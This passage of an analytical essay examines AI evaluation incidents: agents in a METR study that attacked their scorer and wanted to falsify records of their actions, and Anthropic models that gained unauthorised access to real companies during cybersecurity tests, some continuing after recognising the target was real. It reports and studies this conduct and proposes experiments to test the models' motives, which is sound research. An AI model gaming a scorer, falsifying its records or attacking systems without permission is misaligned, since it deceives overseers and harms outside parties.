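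One could separate these motives by telling an agent the truth about the scorer. An agent that wanted full marks should then submit its answer and stop, while one that wanted a genuine solution, or was curious about what it might find, should carry on. METR could not try this on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model after the attack.

Some agents risked ruining their own tests to gather information for the others. They may have cared about the group, or they may have thought they had already failed and had nothing to lose. One such agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the danger to its own test greater than the likely benefit, which suggests that at least some of the agents still cared about their own results. Comparing agents that thought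 they had failed with agents that did not, when both had the same chance to help, would show more clearly how much the agents cared about the others.

The agents generally don't seem to have thought that the attack was permitted. METR examined samples of 10 to 30 records and often found agents acknowledging that their own or other agents' behaviour was outside the task. It found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and others were taking part.

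All this evidence comes from what the agents wrote, and a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that led to its choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the classifications, and METR had no time to check them carefully. That model had taken part in the attack and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. But METR also found that many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, yet showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. If they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, they had less reason to make it misleading. The broad finding about the scorer therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

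Anthropic's models differed in what they believed was real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to unauthorised access. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were in fact connected to the internet. A model that attacked a real company may have wanted to complete the exercise and believed that the company was simulated, or it may have known that the company was real and wanted to complete the exercise anyway.

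Signs that the targets were real appeared during the runs, so we can see how the models responded to new evidence. An internal research model treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, but it stopped when it concluded that one was real. This is good evidence that its earlier actions depended on a false belief, though it doesn't show that the model would always stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and it did not stop in any of them. Anthropic says that the models which continued did so because they assumed the real company must be part of the exercise, but it describes Opus 4.7 reasoning this way in only two of the runs. In the other two, Opus 4.7 may have made the same assumption without writing it down, or it may have cared more about finishing the exercise than about whether it had permission. Telling it plainly that the company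 was real and had not agreed to take part would help to distinguish these explanations.

Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. It noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it encountered gave the year as 2026. It took this date, which was correct, as a sign that someone had staged the systems. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation, so it had some reason to believe this. But it may also have accepted weak evidence because it wanted to complete the exercise.

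Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, since the three models faced different scenarios. It also says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Mythos 5 could still have believed what suited the goal it was given. To test this, researchers could run Mythos 5 in a properly sealed copy of the test, hold the evidence about the simulation constant, and vary how much the model stood to gain by continuing. If it became more ready to believe in the simulation as the gain increased, its desires would be influencing its beliefs.
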